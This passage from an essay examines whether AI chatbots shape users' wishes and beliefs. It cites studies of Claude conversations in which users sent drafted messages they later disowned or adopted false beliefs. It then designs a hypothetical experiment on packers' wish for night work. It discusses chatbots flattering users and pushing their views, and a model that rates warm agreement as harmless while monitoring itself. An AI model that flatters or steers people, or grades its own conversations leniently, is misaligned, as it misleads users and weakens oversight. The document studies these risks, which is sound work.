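In 0.018% of conversations, there was evidence that a user had actually done something against their values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases come closest in the study to failing Frankfurt's test, because the users rejected what they had done as not their own.

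Some of this regret may be ordinary disappointment, however, because regret depends on how things turn out. Many of these messages led to rejection or a quarrel, and someone whose message had worked might have felt that Claude had found the right words for her.

Lack of regret is even harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a false belief, and in many cases acted on it, in 0.048% of conversations. Most of those users still held the belief. They found no cases in which a user's values had visibly changed for the worse. We would expect this if such changes never happen, but also if they are so complete that nobody complains. People who regret a message may also never tell the chatbot. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, though disappointed users and misread transcripts could inflate them.

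Users' approval at the time does not safeguard them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

### What an outsider can test

A researcher who can't rely on Marta's own account can still test how her wish, and the wishes of people like her, respond to changes. Suppose Plover agrees to an experiment with 4,000 packers in many ports. Half, chosen at random, get the chatbot now, and the others join a waiting list. After a year, 38% of the users want permanent nights, compared with 30% of the waiting list. The researcher then randomly divides the users into four groups. One keeps the chatbot as a comparison, one loses it for three months, one switches to a rival's chatbot that is less agreeable, and one learns what the experiment found.

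| Step | Possible result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare users with the waiting list | 38% against 30% | The chatbot changed what some packers want |
| | No difference | It had no large effect, or pushed equal numbers each way |
| Withdraw the chatbot | Falls to 30% | The extra wishes needed its continued support |
| | Stays at 38% | They have become lasting wants or habits |
| Switch to the rival | Falls to 30% | They do not survive a different influence |
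| | Stays at 38% | They survive at least one |
| Disclose the influence and ask again | Falls to 30% | Some users disown the wish once they know its source |
| | Stays at 38% | Users endorse the wish, or cannot undo the effect |

The comparison with the waiting list can show that the chatbot influenced people, but influence does not make a wish inauthentic. The other steps give more evidence about whether a wish is authentic.

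Withdrawing a chatbot to see whether a preference persists resembles watching what people do when a ruler's control loosens, except that the researcher decides who loses the chatbot. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used a version of this design with a simulated medical diagnosis task. After working with a biased AI system, people did the same task without it and kept making the same kind of error as the AI. Because errors learned from an AI can persist without it, persistence alone is poor evidence that a preference is authentic.

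The rival chatbot also influences the packers. If it argued hard against night work, a fall to 30% might mean only that the packers agree with whichever chatbot they used last. That would suggest their wish for night work is weak, but it wouldn't show what they want when left alone. A fairer trial would include a second rival with the opposite slant.

Disclosure needs its own control group, because learning that a chatbot flatters night workers might put anyone off nights. The researcher should tell half of the waiting list the same thing and see whether the users change their minds more. Since a bare warning did so little in the writing experiments, the disclosure should show the users their own conversations and how much people like them had changed. It would help even more to show them what they had wanted before they started. The choice-blindness experiments give good reason not to trust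 their memories of this, so the researcher should have the packers write down their wishes and reasons at the outset. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who recorded their own judgement before seeing an AI recommendation were harder to mislead, so the written record may protect people as well as measure how they change.

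Tarsney's test needs one more step, in which the researcher gives some people on the waiting list all the available evidence on night work and a week to think. The chatbot has moved packers away from what they would endorse if 25% of this group then want permanent nights, and closer to it if 45% do.

If the extra wishes survive withdrawal of the chatbot, exposure to rivals and a detailed disclosure, it would be hard to justify overriding them on the ground that they were not really the packers' own. They still began with the chatbot, and wishes produced by very thorough shaping might pass all three tests, but most of what people call their own values would pass them too. If the wishes vanish in each test, Plover has little basis for saying that it merely gave people what they wanted.

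### What remains out of reach

Even a perfect experiment would not show whether the chatbot changed Marta's mind. If the chatbot put nobody off night work, 8 of every 38 users who want permanent nights want them because of it, so the chance that Marta is one of those 8 is about 21%. If it put off 5 packers in every 100 and won over 13, the totals would be the same, but the chance that it changed her mind would be 34%. In principle, the figures are consistent with any chance from 21% to 100%. Marta's own record from a year earlier would narrow this range, but people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

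Groups with no exposure to AI are also disappearing. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and that in some countries over half the population uses AI. People who avoid chatbots still read what others write with them, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now draft and refine text with AI. If the packers on the waiting list picked up half of the chatbot's effect from their workmates, the true effect would be 16 points, twice the 8-point gap between the groups.

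Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole ports instead of individuals, or by surveying people before a system arrives. Once nearly everyone has a chatbot, researchers can still compare different versions of it. This will reveal a slant that only some versions have, but not one they all share.

Finally, someone has to read the conversations. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model on people would take thousands of hours of work, and he suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add missing context. He would trust these systems only if their training were politically neutral, for example if the feedback came from a random sample of the population. But in the port, most people in a random sample would have grown up reading the cannery's newspaper, so their feedback might reflect its influence.

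Sharma and colleagues faced a smaller version of this difficulty because they used Claude models to rate conversations with Claude. In more than 95% of the test cases, the ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale had only four levels, so a model that rated every severe case as moderate would have met that standard. If Claude tends to rate warm agreement as harmless, it may agree too warmly in conversations and also miss the problem when rating them. A researcher could have the same conversations rated by models from other companies and by people who have never used a chatbot. But the other models may have learned the same tendency from similar text, and people who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find.
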